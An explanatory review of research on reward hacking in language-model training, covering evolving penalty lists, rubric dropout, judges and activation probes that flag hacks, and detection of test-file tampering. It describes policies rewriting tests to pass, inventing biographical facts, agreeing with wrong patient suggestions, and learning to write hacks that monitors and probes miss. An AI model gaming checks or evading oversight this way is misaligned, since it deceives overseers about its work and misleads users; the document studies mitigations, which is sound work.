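The count has to cover many answers. Suppose a word appears in one answer in 1,000 and its rate then rises by 175%, to 2.75 in 1,000. In 1,000 answers, the expected count rises from 1 to 2.75, a difference chance could easily produce. In 100,000 answers, it rises from 100 to 275, while chance typically moves such counts by only 10 to 17.

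Someone also has to know which habits to count. OpenAI's first search included goblins only because one researcher had noticed them. Agreeing with users is another habit that may look fine in a single answer. Wu and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it had made the model too ready to validate what users said, and that the company's standard evaluations and preference data had not detected the change.

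### An audit that runs during training

OpenAI found the cause of the goblins months after the habit had reached users. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Dynalize that looks for such habits during training. The main reward comes from a preference reward model. Every five updates, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 prompts, along with their scores, the sign of each advantage, and the penalties already in force.

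The proposer looks for faults in the rollouts with positive advantages, since training already discourages the rest. It may then write a new penalty with a short title and a description of the behaviour, but it must cite examples from at least two prompts. A second pass discards any proposal that an existing penalty covers, and at most one new penalty enters the list each time. A smaller model, the judge, then checks every rollout against the whole list. The trainer removes a penalty if no rollout triggers it during a full update.

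All this happens alongside training, which continues with the old list until the new one is ready. The reward is:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed penalties that the response triggers

Under the Bradley–Terry rule, people prefer a response with a 0.5-point lead about 62% of the time, so one penalty cancels a modest lead in quality. The next table shows the effect on four invented counselling replies.

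| Reply | Model's score | Advantage | Penalties triggered | New reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: opens with "Okay", recaps at length, asks two questions | 1.4 | +0.4 | 3 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| B: opens with "Okay", otherwise good | 1.2 | +0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| C: good, without these habits | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| D: misses the point | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Without penalties, training favours A, the reply with the most habits. Adding penalties makes it favour C, although B still gets some encouragement because it is otherwise good. The method relies on penalties differing between rollouts for the same prompt, since a penalty applied equally to all of them cancels out.

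Dynalize compares many replies to find a habit but penalises it one reply at a time. The proposer's instructions require a description that a judge can apply to a single reply, because the judge never sees the others. A reply therefore loses 0.5 points for a habit that is harmless in moderation, even if it sounds natural there. Baldo and colleagues accept this penalty for openings such as "Okay", which are a problem only when most replies begin with them.

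The proposer can also react only to what is in front of it, so a habit has to appear before Dynalize can penalise it. If each rollout shows a habit independently with the same probability, the chance that it turns up under at least two of the 16 prompts is:

| Share of rollouts with the habit | Chance of appearing under at least two prompts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 84% |

Even then, the proposer has to notice the resemblance. Dynalize therefore suits habits that spread quickly within a run, and would probably overlook one as rare as the goblins may have been at first. A developer could use the controlled judges from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which have known biases built in, to measure how much Dynalize misses. Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary reward model's biases to compare with the proposer's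 findings.

### Counselling and creative writing

Baldo and colleagues, at the healthcare company Sword Health, trained models on two tasks. The first was to write a counsellor's next reply in a conversation with a patient. The prompts came from 10,000 samples of real conversations, and the reward model was trained on preferences based on clinical psychologists' annotations. The second task was to write a short story, with prompts and a reward model from LitBench, a published dataset of human preferences between stories. In both tasks, the policy was a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B trained for 200 updates.

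They measured quality with outside benchmarks that did not use the reward model. MindEval simulates ten-turn conversations with patients and scores the counsellor from 1 to 6. EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores 96 stories on 22 criteria and converts the result to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
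| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The policies trained without penalties got higher scores from the reward model but did worse on the benchmarks. Dynalize did not entirely remove the late decline, since its final scores were also below its best ones. But those final scores were still higher than the best scores from training on the reward model alone, so stopping that training at its peak would not have done as well.

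Without penalties, the habits became extreme. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In the writing task, nearly every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, "Okay" spread in the same way at first, and stopped spreading only when a penalty that explicitly covered it was added.

One patient, asked about a moment of irritation, said that it "kinda took over". The reply from the policy trained without penalties began with "Okay", went back over the week, mentioned a family brunch that morning and offered a choice of three exercises, one of which was to wait three seconds before reacting. The Dynalize policy's reply was a question about what it had looked like when the irritation took over. A patient might welcome the longer reply once, but as a pattern it means that each remark is met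 with exercises.

In the counselling run, the proposer wrote 20 penalties. When the judge applied them to replies from the policy trained without penalties, more than 90% triggered at least one. The average reply from that policy triggered more than four, compared with fewer than two for Dynalize. The 15 penalties from the writing run cover cosmic stakes, endless epilogues and villains who convert after a short speech. They also cover stray Chinese characters and broken words in the middle of English sentences, which appeared in some well-scored stories by the 15th update.

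The habits also appeared in the written reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The LitBench prompts come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum. Without penalties, the share of reasoning texts that named the forum rose from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues note that the model produces its answer from text that includes the reasoning, so patterns that training encourages in one can carry over to the other.

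About half of Dynalize's gain in counselling came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. Over the last part of training, Dynalize led by 1.14 points on this criterion and by 0.19 to 0.35 on the other four, which cover clinical skill, ethics, assessment and the relationship with the patient. The penalties therefore mainly improved the wording of replies, as intended.

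GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients in MindEval and judged both benchmarks, so it may have scored a policy higher for avoiding the faults it had penalised. To test this, Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. Near the end, Dynalize led by 0.46 and 0.64 points with these judges and by 0.45 with GLM 5.2. This makes bias an unlikely explanation for the counselling result, though not for the writing result, which had no second judge. Other researchers cannot repeat the counselling experiment exactly, because the conversations and the reward model are private.

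Some penalties overlap despite the check for duplicates. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern explanations that the patient did not ask for, such as how a breathing exercise affects the nervous system. If three of these were in force together, one explanation would lower the reply's score by 1.5 points. To make up for that, the reply would otherwise have to be good enough for people to prefer it about 82% of the time. Penalties can also be retired too early. One for overlong stories was added at the 25th update, later removed, and had to be restored at the 45th.

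### Teaching the reward model about known habits

If a reward model favours bad habits, a natural remedy is to retrain it on examples of them, and Baldo and colleagues had plenty from the counselling run. For each prompt, they took a reply that triggered no penalties and that the original reward model scored in the top quarter. They paired it with a reply that triggered at least one penalty, and labelled the first as better. This gave about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000.

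The retrained model was about as accurate as the old one on test comparisons, at 78.61% and 78.48%. The MindEval scores of a policy trained on it again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Dynalize found 15 faults in a run with the new reward model. One was new and almost the opposite of the old ones: the policy ended some conversations with a curt "Night." or "Talk soon." The new pairs had mostly taught the reward model to penalize wordiness, so it may have started to reward replies that were too short.

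Baldo and colleagues describe the new faults as mostly different from the earlier ones, but several look familiar, including asking two questions at once, offering menus of options, and restating the patient's words before asking anything. Retraining therefore left some known habits in place and allowed new ones. Shihab and Afrin retrained a step grader on known attacks, which likewise reduced the attacks but did not end them.

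Training on conversations of several turns did not solve the problem either. In another run, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context, so it could have penalized a fourth "Okay" in a row. MindEval scores still rose and then fell, and some of the same habits appeared.

These experiments compare Dynalize only with training that has no penalties, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from updating the list during training, or whether a good list written in advance would have done as well.

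### What a fixed list leaves out

Developers already use fixed lists as rewards. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, and a judge decides which of them a response meets:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with rubric-based rewards, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 updates, they asked three leading models from different companies to check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as wrong if all three models rejected it.

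| Training judge | Wrong credits, medicine | Wrong credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. In 35%, it credited something the response didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the required one. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gains after the 200th update, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

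A better judge therefore helps, but it still grades answers against the rubric it is given. The researchers asked the same three models to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to its starting model. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

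The balance of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. During training, the share of criteria of the first kind that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, and they did not test rubrics with a different balance. The explanation is still plausible, because an author can list the facts a good answer needs but is unlikely to anticipate a habit such as mentioning goblins. Dynalize instead leaves the good qualities to the reward model and uses its list only for faults that have already appeared.

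Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They let the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how probable it finds the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

A gap near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if given the rubric. Across four runs, the gap rose and fell with the three models' rubric scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. It peaked within 100 updates of when those scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But the gap does not show whether the rubric is bad. With the strong judge, it kept shrinking until the end of the medical run, although the answers were getting worse according to judges who did not use the rubrics.

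### Dropping criteria at random

A simpler remedy keeps the list of criteria but makes it less predictable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that general criteria such as "well-organized" recur across prompts. A policy can satisfy this one by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the answer says. They remove a random share of each rubric's criteria at every update. The grader scores all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

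GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, tracked quality on other questions. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, average of updates 400–600 | Science, best | Science, average of updates 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
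| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. Without dropout, the science score fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were missing. In medicine, the best scores with and without dropout barely differed, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would have gained little from dropout there. Late in training without dropout, the policy filled its answers with repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length.

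Dropout leaves the direction of the reward unchanged on average, so it is not obvious why it works. It adds noise, and more of it for some responses than for others. Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both responses keep an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first and 1 point for the second. A trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion therefore gets a less reliable reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

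Duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random dropping. If three criteria contain the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears completely only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises this to one in two, and it improved scores in both subjects at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the rollouts led to a late medical score of 27.0%, lower than the 28.2% for ordinary training. That method may have given the most weight to the criteria the policy was learning to game.

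Randomly dropping criteria can weaken a shortcut that exploits a listed criterion, but it cannot penalise a fault that isn't on the list.

### Lists that follow the policy

Before Dynalize, DR Tulu also added faults as they appeared. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how it keeps writing negative rules for the hacks it detects during training. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared DR Tulu's approach with fixed rubrics and their own method in writing and roleplay. They defined hacking patterns in advance and counted them in each policy's answers without knowing which method had produced which answers.

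| Reward | Writing, hacking rate | Writing, quality | Roleplay, hacking rate | Roleplay, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.7% | 54.9 | 6.1% | 60.9 |
| One fixed rubric per task | 13.8% | 56.3 | 7.4% | 59.9 |
| Rubric with new criteria added (DR Tulu) | 11.0% | 56.2 | 9.6% | 59.6 |
| EvoRS | 6.5% | 57.0 | 5.3% | 65.7 |

Adding criteria reduced hacking in writing but not in roleplay, and it did not improve quality over the fixed rubric in either. EvoRS can also change how the reward converts judgements into numbers. For example, when a policy invents statistics, a new criterion for sound evidence may lower an otherwise high score only slightly, while a separate penalty can lower it much more. Dynalize is similar here, since each of its penalties subtracts a fixed amount.

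In the most direct test of a fixed list, Li and colleagues took the final reward system from an EvoRS run, with everything it had accumulated, and trained a new policy on it from the start. The new policy's quality score was 56.3 in writing, about level with an ordinary fixed rubric, and 60.6 in roleplay, well below the evolving version. A list of one policy's late faults is apparently a poor guide for a policy that hasn't yet developed its own. The five-point gap in roleplay is hard to dismiss, although the writing differences are small and models judged the quality here too.

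EvoRS also tests each change before adopting it. Every five updates, a model proposes several new versions of the reward system, and the program scores the same recent responses with each of them and with the current version. A new version replaces the current one only if it corrects the fault and leaves the rewards for good responses largely unchanged. Removing the comparison between candidates lowered roleplay quality by 3.2 points, and removing the option to reject them all lowered it by 1.8. Dynalize requires its proposer to cite evidence from two prompts, but doesn't check how a new penalty affects good replies before it takes effect. A trial like EvoRS's might also have shown how little a fifth penalty for unrequested explanations added to the first four.

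## Penalising answers that a second model flags

A penalty can only discourage faults that the check detects. In the counselling experiments, where a model wrote the penalties during training, nobody had a full list of the faults it should have caught. Wong and colleagues instead built tasks with a known flaw in the reward, so they could count the hacks directly and compare them with the responses that a check flagged.

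### Three tasks with a known flaw

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on three tasks. In the first, the policy had to solve medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A program gave a reward of 3.0 for passing all the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, so the policy could define its own function with that name, replace the real tests, and earn the full reward without solving the problem.

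In the second task, the policy answered patients' questions from a medical website. Each question ended with a suggestion from the patient, which was wrong half the time. For example, a question about habits that damage teeth could end by asking whether smoking strengthens the gums. A reply that agreed with a physician's answer earned 1.0, and a wrong reply that agreed with the patient earned 0.5, to imitate a grader biased towards agreement.

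The third task was to write a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. Language models listed the paragraph's factual claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The reward combined scores for detail (the number of claims), correctness (the share that Wikipedia supported) and quality, with a deduction for very simplistic text. The reward was flawed because it counted detail double. The policy would have scored highest by adding true facts, but it learned to invent claims instead.

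In all of these tasks, the hack is easier than doing the task well but earns no more. Wong and colleagues ran each condition ten times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training data. They counted a coding run as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct solutions, or if correct solutions fell below half their starting rate. With no check in place, all ten coding runs counted as hacked.

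### A judge and a probe

One check used the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 as a judge. It read the prompt and the response and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Its instructions explained how the task was graded and described reward hacking in general terms, but did not mention the flaw.

The other check used probes, small networks that read the policy's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it writes. The researchers trained the probes on examples of deception for coding, flattery for medical chat and invented facts for biographies, all taken from other tasks. The policies wrote no reasoning before their answers, so these experiments avoid the problem of penalising written reasoning.

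In the coding task, most training runs still led to reward hacking despite a simple penalty of 3.0 for each flagged response. Policies trained with the judge ended up only slightly better at programming than the starting model, and those trained with the probe ended up slightly worse. The policies had learned to write responses that the checks missed.

Wong and colleagues had measured the checks beforehand on prepared responses:

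| Task | Check | Hacks flagged | Innocent responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Judge | 67% | 4% |
| Coding | Probe | 51% | 10% |
| Medical chat | Judge | 14% | 3% |
| Medical chat | Probe | 18% | 10% |
| Biographies | Judge | 29% | 25% |
| Biographies | Probe | 62% | 27% |

The biography judge flagged innocent responses almost as often as hacks, so a penalty based on its flags would barely favour innocent responses. The coding judge did much better, classifying 86% of the prepared responses correctly, so its failure during training needs another explanation.

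### Errors that a policy can learn

Wong and colleagues simulated checks with random errors by taking the true label of each response, hack or innocent, and flipping a random share of the labels. The simulated checks were 90% and 70% accurate. They did as well as or better than real checks of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing hacking and at preserving programming ability.

The difference is that a policy cannot learn to cause a random error. Suppose two checks each catch 90 of 100 hacks. One misses every hack with a probability of 10%, however the policy writes it. The other misses all hacks of one unusual kind, which at first make up a tenth of the total. With a penalty of 3.0, every hack earns an average of 0.8 against the first check. Against the second, the usual hacks earn 0.5 and the unusual ones 3.5, so training makes the unusual kind more common:

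| Share of hacks of the unusual kind | Caught by the check with random errors | Caught by the check with learnable errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% |

A test before training would rate the two checks as equally accurate.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by planting errors in a grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. The same was true when the grader rejected right answers in a particular format, because the policy learned to avoid that format. Wrongly accepting answers was more harmful. When the grader accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the policy began its responses with that word and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the policy wrote imitation code with a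 made-up result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate grader. It also reports that the policy did not exploit the planted error in a version where the error occurred only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra reward the word brought and how often the policy used it at the start.

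The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Egashira and colleagues found that errors on both sides of the true answer led only to a plateau, while errors on one side led to collapse, even though there were fewer of them. This is probably because aiming at the true answer is still the best policy when the grader accepts near misses on both sides, but when it accepts them on only one side, aiming slightly towards that side is safer.

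Random errors can also harm training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test with 40% reversed, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. In another study, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

### What a hack earns against an imperfect check

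Wong and colleagues explain the simulated results by comparing the average reward for hacking with that for an honest attempt. A successful hack earns 3.5, or 0.5 after the penalty. Against a check that is 90% accurate:

hacking: 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8

When hacking typically took off, the policy was solving about 35% of the problems honestly. If the check wrongly flags a tenth of all honest attempts:

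honest attempt: 0.35 × 3.0 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Honesty therefore pays better, but this depends on the accuracy of the check and the difficulty of the problems. The same calculation for other accuracies gives:

| Accuracy of the check | Hacking | Honest attempt, 35% solved | Honesty pays better if the policy solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.55 | more than 0% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 | more than 20% |
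| 70% | 1.4 | 0.65 | more than 60% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.05 | never |

The policy solved only about 20% of the problems at the start, so even the 90% check began near the break-even point. The average also hides differences between problems, which matter because GRPO compares responses to the same problem. On a problem that the policy never solves, an honest attempt earns 0.2 on average and a hack earns 0.8.

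In general, an honest attempt has the higher average reward when:

penalty × (share of hacks flagged − share of honest attempts flagged) > 3.0 × (1 − share of problems solved)

With 35% of the problems solved, the right side is 1.95. The real coding judge's results on the prepared responses give 3.0 × (0.67 − 0.04), or about 1.9, just below that. The probe gives about 1.2. Both penalties were therefore too weak to make honesty earn more reward, even before the policy learned to avoid being flagged.

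The simulated 70% check gives 3.0 × (0.7 − 0.3), also 1.2, so by this calculation the judge should have clearly outperformed it. It did not, probably because the judge's errors are learnable. But most runs with the real checks failed, so matching them is a low standard. A 70% accurate check still leaves hacking with a higher average reward and penalises 30% of honest attempts.

### Larger penalties and lower thresholds

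The inequality above implies that a larger penalty should help, and mostly it did. Half the original penalty was too weak to reduce hacking, and stronger penalties prevented more of it. But when Wong and colleagues doubled the weight and made the penalty grow with the probe's suspicion score, 40% of the runs degenerated into wrong answers.

For example, suppose the penalty is 6.0 times a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A serious attempt that fails, with a suspicion score of 0.2, earns 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7. A trivial program that just returns its input, with a score of 0.03, earns 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. On problems the policy cannot solve, the update therefore favours the trivial program, and the policy may then start submitting it on problems it could have solved. A minimum-content check like the ones that would catch a stock sentence could prevent this. Such failures were rare, affecting 12 of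 the 670 training runs in the study, all 12 in coding.

A developer can also lower the suspicion score at which a response is flagged, which catches more hacks but flags more innocent responses. In medical chat, a lower threshold raised the share of hacks that the probe flagged from 18% to 75%, and the share of innocent responses it flagged from 10% to 48%. The gap between the two shares, which determines how much the penalty favours honesty, grew from 8 to 27 points. Missing most of the hacks was worse than flagging nearly half of all innocent responses.

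### Stronger judges

A judge's accuracy on prepared examples was a poor guide to how well it worked in training. In the coding task, GLM 5.1, a larger model, classified 85.2% of the prepared responses correctly, compared with 85.7% for Qwen3. Yet policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3. Stronger judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before scoring improved Qwen3's accuracy but worsened GLM 5.1's.

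Adding a second judge may help less than expected. In Wong and colleagues' first three training runs against Qwen3 as the judge, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which the policy had not trained against, was also 30% to 34% lower. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made so many of the same errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

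A probe trained on examples of the actual hack did much better. Wong and colleagues collected responses from three runs that had hacked, trained a new probe on them and repeated the runs with the same seeds, and none hacked. The probe also suppressed hacking with new seeds, but the policy's activations shifted and lowered the probe's scores, so the probe might have missed later hacks. The method also requires several failed runs to learn from, which would probably cost too much in a large training run.

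### Easier problems

Wong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the coding problems. The policy could initially solve about 20% of the standard set and 49% of an easier set. Without any check, all the runs on the standard set hacked, but only 60% of those on the easier set did, and they began about 70 updates later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set hardly changed the results, so the runs that didn't hack had not just run out of time to find the hack.

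Without a check, a hack always earns a reward of 3.5, at least as much as an honest attempt, so easier problems cannot make honesty more rewarding than hacking. They can, however, reduce the advantage that the first hacks receive. Suppose one of 16 rollouts is a hack. If three of the other 15 solve the problem, the average reward is 1.25 and the hack's advantage is +2.25. If seven solve it, the average is 2.0 and the hack's advantage falls to +1.5, the same as for each of the seven honest solutions. This calculation omits the division by the standard deviation, which these runs also used.

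In these runs, even among policies that had learned to hack, those trained on the easier problems scored about 4 points higher on the same test problems than those trained on the standard set. Wong and colleagues take this as support for the idea that easier problems limit how much programming ability a policy loses once it starts to hack. Easier problems do have an obvious drawback if the aim is to teach the policy to solve hard ones.

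### Dropping flagged responses

With probes, dropping a flagged response worked better than penalising it. A penalty rewards any change that lowers the probe's score, including a change in the policy's activations that leaves the hack in place. A dropped response has no advantage value, so the update contains less information about what the probe detects. In the coding task, dropping responses kept the policy's activations from shifting to suit the probe, although some runs still hacked. Dropping responses did not help when judges did the flagging.

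Even with perfect labels, dropping flagged responses from the update did not reliably prevent hacking. Wong and colleagues dropped every response that met their definition of a hack, which was replacing the tests without solving the problem, and four of the ten runs still hacked. Responses that replaced the tests and also solved the problem stayed in the update and earned the full reward of 3.5. Training could therefore reinforce replacing the tests through these correct solutions, and dropping the hacks did nothing to discourage it.

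A small experiment can easily miss this. An earlier benchmark by the same team used three runs per condition and half as many updates, and dropping hacks with perfect labels appeared to work, leaving a hacking rate of 0.9%. If four in ten runs fail, three runs will all succeed about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The shorter training may also have hidden the problem.

In that benchmark, penalties based on a real probe prevented hacking completely, even though the probe was less accurate than a simulated check with 90% accuracy, under which one run still hacked. This seems to contradict the later result about random errors, but the researchers had trained the probe on examples of the same kinds of hack, so it resembled the later probe that suppressed hacking well. Random errors are better than learnable ones at a given accuracy, but a check trained on the same kinds of hack can still work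 better than a check with either kind of error.

### Medical chat and biographies

Wong and colleagues then combined these changes in the other two tasks. For both checks, they used lower thresholds and easier prompts. They also used a stronger judge, and they dropped answers that the probe flagged instead of penalising them.

In medical chat, the improved judge reduced the hacking rate by 23.2 percentage points compared with no check, to about the rate of a policy trained without the flaw, without reducing the quality of the answers. The improved probe reduced hacking by 22.4 points and performance by 1.2 points.

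The two checks differed much more in biographies. The judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points and the probe by only 9. The scores for the finished policies, each on a scale from 0 to 1, show what this meant for the text:

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Without the flaw | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| With the flaw, no check | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
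| With the flaw, simple judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| With the flaw, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| With the flaw, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge restored the balance between the three scores, but correctness remained well below the 0.49 reached without the flaw. Repairing the reward would therefore have been better than adding even the best of these checks. The hacking would not have shown up in the team's overall performance measure, which weights the three scores equally and includes the deduction for simplistic text. That measure was higher for the policy with no check (1.46) than for the one with the improved judge (1.25), because invented details raised the first of the three scores more than they lowered the other two.

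When the researchers undid the changes one at a time, they found that the lower threshold and the stronger judge were both essential. A stronger judge can probably draw on more facts about famous people and so detects more false claims. The biography probe flagged more than two thirds of the hacks in the prepared examples, but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking rose sharply in training.

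Wong and colleagues emphasise that none of their methods fully prevented hacking without affecting performance, although the improved judge came close in medical chat. They tested a single small model on tasks with one known flaw each, and larger models may learn more sophisticated hacks. They set most of the thresholds using labelled examples from the tasks, which a developer facing an unknown hack would not have. They recommend using checks alongside careful task design, not instead of it.

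### When a program can detect the tampering

Some hacks leave evidence that a program can check without a judge. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the policy has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 (83 − 96/6 − 10). It returns a solution file and a test file, and can change either. On this example, one policy failed to find a solution and rewrote the test to accept anything, while another changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

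Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on this task, and only two learned to hack. They then trained the other six to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in about 1.2% of them. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of the six learned to hack in most of their responses. The researchers tried several remedies on the worse affected of the two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

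One was a penalty for hacking, under which a response that passed only by tampering earned 1 − p instead of 1, with p set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. All three values brought hacking below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the policy continued to improve at the real task. The reliability of the check helps explain this result. In this task, a wrong solution can pass only if the policy has changed a file in a forbidden way. A program can detect such a change by comparing the files with the originals, so the check has no errors for the policy to learn to exploit.

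Hacking still received a positive reward after the penalties. With a penalty of p, a policy that can solve a share s of the problems honestly gets more reward from honesty when s is greater than 1 − p. A penalty of 0.25 is therefore enough only if the policy can solve more than 75% of the problems, while a penalty of 0.75 is enough if it can solve more than 25%. The larger penalties also generalised better to other programming tests. On HumanEval, for example, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% without a penalty to 15% with the largest penalty.

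Telling the policy not to tamper with the test stopped the hacking faster but damaged its ability to do the task. With a strictly worded instruction, the share of problems it really solved fell to zero. Removing the cheating examples from the imitation data before training began worked best. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the policy solved about 78% of the problems. Filtering requires the true result of every example once, while a penalty requires a check on every rollout. Filtering would not have helped the two models that learned to hack without the imitation data.

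### Penalties for two specific hacks

In medical exam questions, the fault can be in how the policy presents its reasoning. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, asked models to reason in a marked section and then choose one of four answers. They targeted two known hacks: stating the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, and writing the reasoning outside that section. The reward was:

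reward = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × penalty for revealing the answer − 0.3 × penalty for misplaced text

Correctness is 1 for a right answer in the proper format, 0 for a wrong answer in the proper format, and −1 if both the answer and the format are wrong. A small language model detects revealed answers by comparing the meaning of the reasoning with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals the similarity. The other penalty is a fixed amount for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

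The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 exam questions, then tested them on 200 more from the same exam and 200 from a different set of health questions.

| Model and training | Same exam, right answers | Same exam, hacking | Other questions, right answers | Other questions, hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, trained without penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
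| Llama, trained with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen, original | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen, trained without penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen, trained with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

The penalties clearly reduced hacking in the Qwen model on both sets of questions. The Llama model hacked less on the exam questions, but on the other questions it hacked slightly more and gave fewer right answers than the version trained without penalties. With only 200 questions in each test, chance could explain most of the differences between the two trained Llama models.

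Bin Tarek and Beheshti measured hacking with the same phrase comparison and word count that they used for the penalties. If a policy had learned to reveal the answer in words unlike the stock phrases, its measured hacking rate would therefore have fallen too. Wong and colleagues avoided this weakness by labelling hacks independently of the checks.
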